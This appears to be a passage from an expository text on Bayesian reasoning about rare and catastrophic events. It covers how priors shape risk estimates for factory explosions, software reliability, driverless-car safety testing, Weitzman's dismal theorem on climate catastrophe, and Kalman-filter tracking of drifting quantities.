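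Analysts can adopt a divided prior unintentionally. Xue, Zito and Miller (2024), in *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary*, explain that people often give a Beta prior the mean they expect and then lower a + b to make it vaguer. When the mean is close to zero, this pushes most of the probability even closer to zero. In one of their calculations, the prior mean and the true probability were both 1 in 1,000, a + b was 10, and there were 100 observations. The 95% intervals contained the true probability only about 10% of the time. They recommend instead choosing the Beta distribution with the highest density at the expected value.

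All three inspectors' estimates approach zero, but their disagreement can still matter. After 1,000 batches, the cautious and divided inspectors differ by only 0.09 percentage points, which would be worth 18 cents on the even-money bet of $100 in the coin example. If an explosion would cost $1 billion, however, the expected loss per batch is p times $1 billion, or about $909,000 for the cautious inspector and $10,000 for the divided one. A safety system that prevents explosions and costs $50,000 a batch is therefore worth buying by the cautious inspector's estimate but not by the divided inspector's. An estimate of p that is wrong by a factor of 91 makes the expected loss wrong by the same factor, so relative error matters more than absolute error when the loss is huge.

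Before the record began, the divided inspector gave a thousand uneventful batches a probability of 93%, the confident inspector 91% and the cautious inspector 9%. The record is therefore evidence against the cautious inspector, but it hardly distinguishes the other two, whose estimates of p differ ninefold. Someone who began undecided between the cautious and divided priors would now favour the divided one by about ten to one. Yet this person would estimate p at about 1 in 11,000, nine times the divided inspector's estimate, because most of the risk comes from the remaining one-in-eleven chance that the cautious inspector is right.

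If one of the thousand batches had exploded, the cautious inspector's estimate would have been 1 in 550 and the divided inspector's 1 in 991. The 91-fold disagreement between them would have shrunk to less than twofold.

### How many occurrences are enough

Fudenberg, He and Imhof (2017), in *Bayesian posteriors for arbitrarily rare events*, proved a general result about how much data an agent needs to estimate an event's probability p. They assume that the prior density is positive and continuous between 0 and 1 and behaves like some power of p near 0, with a similar condition near 1, as every Beta prior does. Then, for any tolerance ε, there is a number N such that if the expected number of events in n observations, np, is at least N, the agent's posterior mean will be within a fraction ε of the true p with probability at least 1 − ε.

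N depends on the prior and the tolerance but not on p. An event a thousand times rarer requires a thousand times as many trials, but the same expected number of occurrences. The best earlier result required the expected number to grow in proportion to 1/p. Fudenberg and colleagues also show that their condition on n and p cannot be weakened.

For a uniform prior they give an explicit threshold of 2/ε³, so 250 expected occurrences are enough for the estimate to be within 20% of the truth with 80% probability. A direct calculation gives a figure nearer 40. A strong prior can raise the threshold greatly. If the true risk at the factory were 1%, 10,000 batches would produce about 100 explosions, and the confident inspector's estimate would still be only about half the true risk.

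The theorem is of little help to an agent who has seen no events. If np were 3, the chance of seeing none would be only 5%, so when an agent has a clean record, np was usually small. All three inspectors satisfy the theorem's conditions, and it allows them to disagree as widely as they do.

Fudenberg and colleagues also apply their approach to a physician choosing between a routine operation and a new drug, either of which can in rare cases cause a life-threatening complication. If the operation is safer, the physician will very probably recognize this once the expected number of complications among patients given the drug is large enough, provided that patients who had the operation make up a reasonable share of the data. The operation need not have caused any complications.

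Their counterexample is a prior whose density is proportional to e^(−1/p). It gives some probability to every range of values between 0 and 1, but the density vanishes exponentially fast near zero, so an agent with this prior is extremely reluctant to believe that anything is very safe. After n event-free trials, the agent's estimate of the event's probability is about 1/√n. After ten thousand such trials, the estimate is still about 1%, more than thirty times the bound from the rule of three.

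Observing events doesn't help this agent much either. If the true p is 1 in 1,000, a million trials will produce about 1,000 events, and the agent's estimate will still be about 60% too high. The number of trials it needs grows with the square of 1/p, so the expected number of events it needs grows without limit as p shrinks. For any fixed p, the prior's influence eventually disappears, as one would hope from Doob's theorem, but this is less useful for rarer events.

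### Outcomes nobody has seen

The inspectors knew which event to worry about, but sometimes an agent wants the probability of outcomes that have never appeared and that nobody has listed. A biologist who has trapped 400 moths may want to know the chance that the next one will belong to a species not yet in the sample. Statisticians call the total probability of the unseen outcomes the missing mass. The usual estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the share of observations whose outcome appeared exactly once. If 20 of the 400 moths are the only ones of their species in the sample, the estimate is 5%.

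The Good-Turing estimate works well for distributions with a fat tail, in which extreme values become improbable more slowly than exponentially. Samples from such a distribution keep including outcomes that appear only once, which the estimate counts. The estimate fails if each outcome is half as probable as the one before. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no method succeeds for every distribution, if success means getting within any chosen relative error, with any chosen probability short of certainty, given enough data.

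Mossel and Ohannessian's proof starts from a distribution with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. They split every outcome after the first into a pair, giving one member a quarter of the pair's probability and the other three quarters. The statistician doesn't know which member of each pair is more probable. They then pick a pair far down the list and a sample size large enough to reach it. However far down the pair is, there is a probability of at least 2 in 10,000 that the sample will contain every outcome up to the pair's first member and nothing beyond it.

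The missing mass then consists of the second member and everything after the pair. Everything after the pair has the same total probability as the pair, so the missing mass is either 1.75 or 1.25 times the pair's probability, depending on which member is larger. Both arrangements can produce the same sample, and any method must give the same estimate for the same sample. That estimate can't be close to both values, because one is 40% larger than the other. An adversary can therefore go down the list and arrange each pair in whichever way defeats the method, producing a single distribution on which the method keeps failing at larger and larger sample sizes.

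The theorem proves only that the method misses by more than 0.01% with a probability of more than 0.01%, although Mossel and Ohannessian did not try hard to find the largest figures they could prove. It shows that some error will remain however much data arrives, unless the statistician assumes something about the distribution, but not that estimates of missing mass are usually far off. A Bayesian's posterior mean is one possible method, so no choice of prior avoids the problem.

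A similar result holds for the chance that the next observation will exceed every earlier one, such as a flood higher than any on record. Both problems become solvable with the right assumption. For example, if the statistician assumes that each outcome's probability is a fixed fraction of the previous outcome's, they can estimate that fraction from the common outcomes and extrapolate to the unseen ones. But the assumption that common and unseen outcomes follow the same pattern is then part of the prior, and the common outcomes alone cannot confirm it.

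### Testing software for extreme reliability

Engineers run into these limits when they have to show that a computer system almost never fails. The most commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could show that complex software is this reliable.

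If a program fails at a constant but unknown rate and has run for some period without failing, an observer who began with a flat prior over the rate should give even odds that it will do so for the same length of time again. This observer would need to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving even odds that it will run for another billion.

An observer with a stronger prior needs less testing, but mainly because the prior already assumes most of the conclusion. In one example, a program must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing, and it has passed a 1,000-hour test. Under one prior that just meets this requirement after the test, the chance was already 46% before it, so the test added only four percentage points.

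This result depends on the kind of prior as well as its strength. An observer who, like the divided inspector, thought the program would either fail almost at once or run nearly forever could learn much more from the test. In the same model, someone who gives the program a 37% chance of failing within the first hour and a 16% chance of running for a million hours will also reach 50% after 1,000 clean hours. Such a prior is not absurd for software, which has no parts to wear out. But the test can only rule out early failure, and it does almost nothing to show that a program that survives the first thousand hours will last a million.

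Evidence that a program is nearly perfect has to come from other sources, and Littlewood and Strigini doubt that those sources are strong enough. If a development method has succeeded on all ten of its past projects, an observer who started with no prior knowledge should give the next project a 1/12 chance of failure, or about 8%. That estimate assumes that the projects are alike, but nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between programs, so the reference class problem applies here too. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its formal specification, but the specification may not match the world where the program runs.

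Finding and fixing bugs gives diminishing returns, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running time.

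Butler and Finelli reached similar conclusions at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At exactly that failure rate, one copy would run for about 1.1 million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. They then fitted a trend to the failure rates of six experimental programs as programmers removed bugs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be removed to meet the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

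Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and that engineers can test quickly. If a program gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to expect a failure. A digital flight control system handles about ten inputs a second, so its engineers can't shorten testing this way.

### Driverless cars

The best-known calculation for driverless cars is in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), which starts from the 2013 death rate on American roads of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a similar death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles,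 and showing reliably that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion. Nearly 100 deaths would be expected over each of these two longer distances.

More common harms require far fewer miles. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher. In both zero-event calculations, a fleet with the human rate would be expected to have three events.

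In a 2025 exchange on a system-safety mailing list, Derek Jones asked why anyone should assume a fleet of only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what people can know before they allow cars onto the roads in large numbers. Data from a large fleet already in service would come after that decision. Aviation regulators know that most airliner types have turned out to be safe, but when they certify a new type, they still have to judge whether it will be an exception.

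In 2026, large fleets can collect road evidence that test fleets could not, but the public bears the risk while they do. Whatever a fleet's mileage, its record will be much better evidence about crashes and injuries than about deaths, because deaths are much rarer.

Strigini also thinks it unrealistic to treat mileage as the only evidence, since developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road. But those precautions are hard to turn into a prior. When there are few or no failures, the details of the prior strongly affect the answer, and *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that inventing details just to complete the prior risks "dangerously unsound reasoning". The paper instead uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate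 is below some level. The method then searches all the priors that fit this statement and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

Suppose an assessor has some confidence that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, and wants 95% confidence that it is no higher than the human rate. The most pessimistic prior assigns the assessor's initial confidence to a rate of exactly a tenth of the human rate. It puts the remaining probability just above the human rate, where a car worse than human drivers is most likely to have a record with no deaths. With Kalra and Paddock's death rate, the assessor needs the following mileage.

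| Prior confidence in a tenth of the human rate or less | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 94% | 20 million |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) observes that fairly high prior confidence could bring the required testing down to a feasible level, and the last row is consistent with this. But the case for the car then rests mostly on the prior, because ten million death-free miles multiply the odds by only 1.1. If a regulator starts at 90%, requires 95% and has to decide after ten million miles, even a record with no deaths will raise its confidence to only about 91%, so its refusal is prior-bound. Conservative inference protects the regulator from arbitrary details in the prior, but it can't supply the 90%, which has to come from engineering evidence that someone else may judge differently.

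Later work relaxes some of the method's assumptions. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) allows for records that contain some failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for a failure on one run to make failure on the next more or less likely, in which case the number of runs may overstate the evidence.

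*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reviews two further developments. The first is staged deployment, in which a company puts cars on the road in steps. At each step it calculates a conservative lower bound on the chance of operating without failure for a limited period ahead, which limits the early risk while evidence accumulates. The second is a method by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues for cars whose software changes. It applies evidence from before an update to the new version, assuming that the update was an improvement. Such methods can make better use of scarce mileage, but Littlewood and Strigini had already pointed out that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse the system might become. A developer who wants to rely on the old miles therefore needs separate grounds for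 confidence in each update.

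## Fat tails and the expected loss

The three factory inspectors disagreed about how often an explosion would happen, but not about how large the loss would be. For many hazards, the size of the loss also varies, and the worst possible loss may be far larger than any on record. The expected loss can then still depend on the prior even when evidence has settled nearly everything about ordinary outcomes.

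Suppose an insurer has records of 1,000 industrial accidents that each cost at least $1 million. The costs follow a Pareto distribution, a standard fat-tailed distribution in which the chance that an accident costs more than x million dollars is x^(−α). When α is 1.16, the costliest 20% of accidents cause about 80% of the losses. The insurer can use its records to place α between about 1.09 and 1.23 with 95% confidence, which puts the median cost between $1.76 million and $1.89 million. But the average cost, α/(α − 1) million dollars, varies from $5.3 million to $12 million over the same range. Two insurers with priors weighted towards opposite ends of the range will therefore agree about a typical accident but charge very different premiums.

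Averaging the recorded losses directly doesn't solve the problem. Nassim Taleb stresses in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that averages of fat-tailed quantities settle very slowly. Cutting the typical error of an average to a tenth takes 100 times as much data for a thin-tailed quantity, but about 18 million times as much when α is 1.16. The recorded average is also more likely to be too low than too high, because rare, enormous losses make up much of the true average and most records contain too few of them.

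The insurer example started with a fat-tailed distribution. More surprisingly, the economist Martin Weitzman started with a normal distribution, which has thin tails, and derived an infinite expected value.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much a society should give up now to protect people living about two centuries later. He set present consumption to 1 and used C for future consumption after climate damage and Y for the natural logarithm of C. Y is 0 if consumption hasn't changed and about −2.3 if it has fallen to a tenth of its present level.

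A little extra consumption is worth more to people who have less. In the model, the value of an extra unit, called marginal utility, is C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. With η at 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. Since C is e^Y, marginal utility is e^(−ηY). Its expected value, discounted for the passage of time, is the amount of present consumption society would give up for one more guaranteed unit in the future.

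If Y has a normal distribution with known mean μ and known standard deviation s, there is a simple formula:

expected marginal utility = e^(−ημ + η²s²/2)

With μ at 0, s at 0.5 and η at 2, this is 1.65. Now suppose that μ is known but s is not. Weitzman gives s a prior proportional to s^(−k), the only form that does not depend on the units of measurement. A larger k puts less weight on large values of s. The agent then sees n independent values of Y, whose average squared distance from μ is v. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood of these observations gives the posterior:

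posterior for s ∝ s^(−(n+k)) × e^(−nv/(2s²))

When s is large, the exponential factor is close to 1, so the posterior falls only as a power of s. To predict the next value of Y, the agent averages the normal density over this posterior, and the result is a Student-t distribution:

predictive density of y ∝ [1 + (y − μ)²/(nv)]^(−(n+k)/2)

Near the middle, this distribution looks much like a normal curve. Far out on the bad side, it falls in proportion to |y|^(−(n+k)), while marginal utility grows in proportion to e^(η|y|). An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so for every finite n and every k, the product grows without limit and the expected marginal utility is infinite.

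Weitzman says the Student-t distribution has n + k degrees of freedom, but his formula implies n + k − 1, since a Student-t density with d degrees of freedom has the exponent −(d + 1)/2. The error doesn't affect the result, because the expected value is infinite for any number of degrees of freedom.

The formula for known s also explains the infinity. Expected marginal utility grows with s as e^(η²s²/2), but n observations can reduce the weight on very large values of s only by a factor of about s^(−n). However large n is, this reduction can't offset the growth, so the expectation is finite only if the prior's own weight on large values falls fast enough.

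Weitzman credits this example to John Geweke. Geweke (2001), in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility*, showed that expected utility may not exist for the kind of utility function Weitzman uses, and that small changes in the distribution or in prior information can determine whether it does. Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues (2012), in *On the stability of the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility*, add that statistical tests often cannot tell the rival distributions apart. They recommend replacing the normal distribution of log consumption with a more flexible one that allows for frequent extremes but always gives a finite expected utility. This makes the calculation possible, but the analyst is then choosing how fast the far tail falls instead of inferring it from the data.

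In 2007, Weitzman extended Geweke's example to a world whose parameters keep changing. His 2009 paper applies the example to catastrophes and generalizes it beyond the normal distribution. He named the result the dismal theorem. It holds even for distributions that limit how bad an outcome can be for any given s, because larger values of s allow worse outcomes.

### Why more observations do not remove the infinity

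Suppose k is 1, η is 2, μ is 0 and v is 0.25, so that the observed spread matches a standard deviation of 0.5. Each outcome contributes its probability density times its marginal utility. As outcomes get worse, this contribution falls until Y reaches −n/2, then keeps rising. More observations move that turning point to lower levels of consumption. It is at 8% of today's consumption with five observations, one part in 22,000 with 20, and about two parts in 10²² with 100, which is far too little to keep anyone alive.

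Each new observation therefore pushes the dangerous region further out without eliminating it. The convergence is pointwise but not uniform. For any particular outcome, enough data will bring its contribution as close as one likes to the value it would have if s were known. But however much data the agent has, some worse outcomes still contribute far too much, and they make the total infinite.

Unlike in the failures of washout in earlier sections, the observations here are independent and relevant, the process is stable, and the posterior for s converges to the truth. An agent who wanted to bet on whether consumption would fall by a tenth would soon have enough evidence. The expected value still depends on the prior because calculating it gives unlimited weight to a region where the agent has no observations.

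### A floor under consumption

Nobody would pay an infinite price, so Weitzman keeps the price finite by assuming that consumption has a floor, D, at which people die. He derives the floor from a parameter λ that resembles the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of death. When η is 2, D is 1/(1 + λ). Studies of individual choices suggest that λ is roughly 100 times a year's consumption, which puts the floor at about 1% of present consumption. Weitzman thinks λ should be much higher for the loss of civilization, and a value of 1,000 puts the floor at about 0.1%.

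For the same example, the table shows how much outcomes below the floor add to expected marginal utility. Expected marginal utility would be 1.65 if s were known to be 0.5.

| Floor, as a share of present consumption | Added with 5 observations | Added with 20 observations |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 1.3 | 0.00006 |
| One thousandth | 18 | 0.000005 |
| One millionth | 580,000 | 0.00001 |
| One trillionth | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 12 |

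With five observations, lowering the floor from a hundredth to a thousandth changes the answer completely, while with 20, no floor above a millionth makes a noticeable difference. The theorem is true in both columns, since a low enough floor always produces an enormous number, but how much it matters in practice depends heavily on the effective sample size.

Weitzman suggests treating each observation as the findings of one scientific or economic study. Studies of the same climate share data and assumptions, so twenty of them may amount to far fewer independent observations. The calculation also assumes that Y would be normal if s were known, and observations from the middle of the distribution hardly test that assumption far out in the tail. By contrast, Weitzman considers asteroid impacts much less troubling, because astronomers know a good deal about orbits and the frequency of past collisions.

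The choice of λ matters even when the probability of catastrophe is known. In one of Weitzman's examples, civilization has a 0.5% chance of ending, λ is 1,000, and society would give up 83% of its consumption to remove the risk. By the same formula, it would give up 33% if λ were 100 and 5% if λ were 10.

Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, tried to estimate from American data how much people should be willing to pay to avoid catastrophic warming. The value of a statistical life was about $10 million, or 200 years of average income. If a rise of 10°C would be equivalent to the death of humanity and had a 1-in-20 chance of happening, each person should be willing to pay about ten years' income to avoid it. Weitzman conceded that this estimate had many serious flaws. The philosopher David Frank (2017) raises a further difficulty in *Ethics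 of the scientist qua policy advisor* by asking whether the value of a civilization is just the sum of the values of the lives in it, which could not be determined from market data.

### Objections to the utility function

William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, argues in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on both the uncertainty and people's preferences. One condition is that marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus doubts that people's preferences are this extreme, since society spends very little on protection against asteroids.

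Robert Pindyck also rejects unbounded marginal utility. *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) recounts that Pindyck capped it and found that a fat-tailed risk could then be preferable to a thin-tailed one. Weitzman's 2011 article shows how this can happen, with two distributions of warming that have the same median for greenhouse gases at 700 parts per million. The fat-tailed distribution gives a 3.2% chance of at least 10°C of warming, and the thin-tailed one only 0.1%. But the thin-tailed distribution gives a higher chance of at least 5°C, 29% against 25%, so it would be the worse risk if everything beyond 5°C were equally bad.

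Weitzman replied that infinity is "a side show" and that the real problem is how much the answer depends on details nobody understands. Anyone can replace the infinity with a finite number by capping utility, truncating the distribution or choosing a prior that rules out large values of s. But the number then depends on the cap, the truncation or the prior.

Millner thinks this reply is too quick. Some smooth utility functions keep marginal utility finite at zero consumption, and one has a parameter that controls how soon marginal utility levels off. In a very fat-tailed example, raising the parameter from 0.001 to 1 lowers expected marginal utility by a factor of about 100 million, but raising it further has little effect. The tail therefore hardly matters for a range of reasonable functions. Millner also cites a theorem by Graciela Chichilnisky that if utility is bounded, sufficiently improbable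 outcomes cannot change which of two policies is better.

However, the bound on utility determines how improbable a catastrophe must be before it no longer dominates the decision. Utility is also bounded in Weitzman's 83% example, yet a 1-in-200 chance of catastrophe still dominates. Bounding utility removes the mathematical paradox, but people must still decide how bad a catastrophe would be. Millner accepts this and regards the dismal theorem mainly as a challenge to say how society should value catastrophes.

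Asking individuals may not be enough to answer that challenge. Millner constructs a population in which everyone's utility is bounded but people differ in how strongly they dislike risk. A small minority are so averse to it that a planner's sum of everyone's utility becomes infinitely negative while consumption is still above zero. With one choice of numbers, this happens when consumption falls below about 11% of today's level. A survey or a decision about asteroid defence would probably miss this minority. The example requires a population with no upper limit on risk aversion, so it is more a warning about adding up preferences than a reason to expect an infinite total.

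Millner also objects that Weitzman's model leaves out population, even though a catastrophe that reduced consumption to almost nothing would kill most people. The model's measure of future welfare is in effect the average welfare of whoever is alive. Millner prefers to add up the amounts by which people's welfare exceeds a fixed critical level, which makes catastrophes count for less.

### Objections to the rest of the model

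An infinite price for the first extra unit of future consumption doesn't imply that society should give up everything. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange, and separately Larry Karp, pointed out that once society has transferred a fixed amount to the future with certainty, future consumption can't fall below that amount. Marginal utility is then finite, and the best transfer is only part of present consumption.

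Millner accepts the mathematics but doubts that any climate policy can guarantee such a transfer, because catastrophe remains possible under most of them. In Millner's extension of the model, policy changes only the distribution of warming. At high temperatures T, consumption falls in proportion to T^(−γ), and the density of warming falls in proportion to T^(−g). The expected loss is finite only if g is greater than 1 + γ(η − 1). With γ and g both at 2, η has to be below 1.5. With Weitzman's steeper damage function, where γ is about 6.7, η has to be below 1.15. Many economists set η at about 2, so despite this objection the expected loss can still be infinite if policy cannot thin the tail.

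Weitzman's power-law prior for s can also be challenged. Millner observes that the principle of maximum entropy, a common rule for choosing a prior when information is scarce, leads to an exponential prior instead, and says that this makes the posterior thin-tailed. The predictive distribution does lose its power-law tail, but in the normal version of the model expected marginal utility is still infinite, because its value at a given s grows as e^(η²s²/2), faster than the exponential prior declines. Even a bell-shaped prior over s gives a finite answer only if it is narrow enough; with η at 2, its scale parameter can be no more than 0.5.

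In *Cheering Up the Dismal Theorem*, McKitrick attributes the theorem's result to its use of a logarithm. The paper treats that logarithm, Y, as an approximation to the percentage change in consumption that is accurate only for small changes, and replaces it with the exact percentage. If that change is equally likely to be anything from a 25% loss to a 50% gain, a guaranteed dollar two centuries from now is worth 0.9 cents today, after heavy discounting. Extending the range to a 95% loss raises that value to 13 cents.

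But Weitzman defines Y as the logarithm of consumption, so there is no approximation to correct. The expected value of C^(−η) depends only on how probable each level of consumption is, not on the scale used to describe it. McKitrick's answers are finite because the new distribution is uniform and has a lower bound above zero. They also illustrate Weitzman's complaint about arbitrary bounds. McKitrick's formula gives a price of 67 cents if the worst case is a 99% loss instead of 95%, and $6.67 if it is 99.9%.

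### Climate sensitivity in 2009 and now

Weitzman's main example of an uncertain scale was climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in average global temperature if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C, and said it could not exclude substantially higher values. Weitzman combined 22 studies the panel had cited and inferred a 5% chance of more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C.

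Weitzman then allowed for greenhouse gases that warming might release, for example from thawing permafrost. Sensitivity is roughly 1.2°C divided by 1 − f, where f measures how strongly feedbacks amplify warming, so a sensitivity of 3°C corresponds to an f of 0.6. Adding 0.067 to f for the extra gases raises 3°C only to 3.6°C, but it raises 7°C to 11.5°C and 10°C to 22.6°C. Weitzman rounded the last two results to give a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called these "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

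The formula also shows why a fat tail is plausible here. Scientists measure feedbacks more directly than sensitivity, and when f is close to 1, a small error in f produces a large error in sensitivity. Weitzman's 2011 article compares two distributions that both give a 50% chance of more than 3°C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5°C. The fat-tailed one gives a 1.4% chance of more than 10°C, while the thin-tailed one gives less than one in a million. Evidence that fixed only the probabilities at 3°C and 4.5°C could not distinguish between them.

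Scientists have since narrowed the range considerably. In 2021 the IPCC kept the best estimate of 3°C but gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. Much of the improvement came from combining largely independent evidence from the physics of clouds and other feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and the temperatures of past cold and warm periods. A very high sensitivity has to fit all three. If there is a 5% chance of more than 5°C, Weitzman's adjustment for extra gases would raise that threshold to about 7°C, not 11.5°C.

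The prior still affects the upper end of climate sensitivity estimates. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Steven Sherwood and colleagues, 2020) gave a 90% range of 2.3 to 4.7°C. Varying the assumptions, including the prior, raised the top of the range to as high as 5.7°C but moved the middle much less.

### Learning before the damage is done

Weitzman's model has only two periods, so society cannot observe the climate and adjust its policy. David Kelly and Zhuo Tan (2015), in *Learning and Climate Feedbacks*, modelled a planner who updates beliefs about climate sensitivity from new temperature data. The planner takes a long time to learn the exact value, but the probability they assign to the fat tail shrinks quickly, because moderate warming is evidence against a very high sensitivity.

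How much the planner can learn about the tail depends on how quickly different sensitivities produce different temperatures. In a simple model Millner uses, carbon dioxide doubles instantly, and a more sensitive climate takes longer to reach its final temperature. By the time a planet with unlimited sensitivity would have warmed by 1.5°C, one with a sensitivity of 3°C has warmed by 1.18°C, one with 10°C by 1.39°C and one with 20°C by 1.45°C. Good measurements could distinguish 3°C from 10°C long before they could distinguish 10°C from 20°C. The planner can therefore become confident that sensitivity is not very high, but learn little about how high it would be if that belief were wrong.

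The slow response also means that warming in this model has an upper limit at any given date, even if sensitivity has none. Several critics have concluded from this that fat tails in sensitivity don't matter for policy. Millner replies that the limit keeps rising with time. If consumption would reach zero at some temperature, the probability of reaching that temperature will eventually be positive, and if η is at least 1, any positive probability makes the expected loss infinite.

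Learning is valuable only if it comes early enough to change what happens, and Weitzman replied that a disaster would be hard to reverse by the time society recognized it. If carbon dioxide peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, the concentration would still be about 650 after a century and 500 after a thousand years, compared with 280 before industrialization.

### Damage at temperatures nobody has experienced

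Even with a narrower range for sensitivity, economists can't calculate the expected loss without knowing how much harm each temperature would do. Weitzman examined a widely used formula, designed for modest warming, and found that it put the damage from 10°C at only 19% of world output. With growth of 2% a year for two centuries, output would then be 44 times today's level instead of 55 times. Under such a formula, even a fat tail in temperature adds little to the expected loss. The tail can dominate the expected loss under a steeper formula that fits the evidence at 2 or 3°C equally well, and economists can hardly tell the two formulas apart using data from a mild climate.

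Simon Dietz tested how much these choices matter in a detailed climate-economy model, allowing for catastrophe but capping losses at 99% of consumption. Frank reports that, under a policy that stabilizes greenhouse gases at 550 parts per million, the estimated harm from one more ton of carbon dioxide averaged $378 with a very low discount rate and $224 with a higher discount rate and stronger risk aversion. A United States government group had estimated about $43 using the same model with different assumptions. Catastrophic risk raised the estimate greatly, but discounting still mattered, contrary to Weitzman's suggestion that it might be secondary.

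The tail can matter a great deal without being fat. Quiggin (2017) left out outcomes with a probability of 1% or less and ruled out unlimited losses, and still found that most of the social cost of carbon dioxide came from the upper tail of climate sensitivity. This claim is much weaker than the dismal theorem, but it is easier to defend and may be more useful to a policymaker, because it doesn't depend on what happens to marginal utility as consumption approaches zero.

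## Changing environments

In Weitzman's climate example, the agent was trying to learn a fixed spread, so every observation was evidence about the same quantity. But many quantities change while people are measuring them. Voters change their minds between polls, and machines wear out between inspections. Old observations then describe conditions that no longer hold, and beyond some point the agent learns nothing more from a longer record.

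### Tracking a quantity that drifts

Suppose a pollster surveys 2,500 voters every day to estimate a candidate's support. When support is near 50%, sampling error gives each poll a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so its variance, r, is 1. Support also changes each night by a random step with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, so the variance of the steps, q, is 0.01. Statisticians call this a local-level model, in which a hidden quantity follows a random walk and each observation of it includes noise.

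The standard way to track such a quantity is the Kalman filter, which repeats two steps. Let P be the variance of the pollster's posterior after today's poll. Overnight the drift adds uncertainty, and the variance rises to P + q. Tomorrow's poll then lowers it. The reciprocals of variances add when independent evidence arrives, so the new variance satisfies:

1/P_new = 1/(P + q) + 1/r

Early on, each poll removes more uncertainty than the next night's drift adds. As P falls, each poll removes less, until the two effects cancel and P_new equals P. Putting P on both sides and rearranging gives:

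P² + qP = qr, so P = ½ × (√(q² + 4qr) − q)

With q = 0.01 and r = 1, P is about 0.095. Since one poll has a variance of 1, the pollster's whole record gives as much information as 1/0.095, or about 10.5, polls conducted today. The calculations in the table start from a flat prior.

| Daily polls so far | Effective sample size if support is fixed | Effective sample size if support drifts |
|---|---|---|
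| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.9 |
| 20 | 20 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.5 |

The cap equals ½ + √(¼ + r/q), so it depends only on the ratio of noise to drift. Halving the size of the nightly steps would roughly double the cap, to 20.5. This is also why the investor facing a drifting market in *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* stayed uncertain indefinitely.

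The cap is lower for decisions about the future. If the election is 100 days away, the drift until then adds 100 × 0.01 to the variance, bringing the total to about 1.1. Years of daily polls are worth slightly less than a single poll on election day.

### Forgetting

Once P has settled, each new poll moves the pollster's estimate 9.5% of the way towards its result. Today's poll therefore has a weight of 9.5%, yesterday's 8.6% and the previous day's 7.8%. The weights halve about once a week, and polls more than a month old have a combined weight of about 5%. Many forecasters use this pattern, called exponential forgetting, as a rule of thumb, but in the local-level model it follows from Bayes' rule.

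The pollster's starting belief fades at the same rate. If two pollsters begin 20 points apart, each with a prior worth 10.5 polls, they differ by 1 point after 30 days and by less than a thousandth of a point after 100 days, when the prior mean has a weight of about 0.005%. In the coin example, where the prior was worth ten tosses, its weight after 100 tosses was still 9%. Under drift, the prior loses its influence on the belief about the current state faster, because drift makes the old prior obsolete along with the old data.

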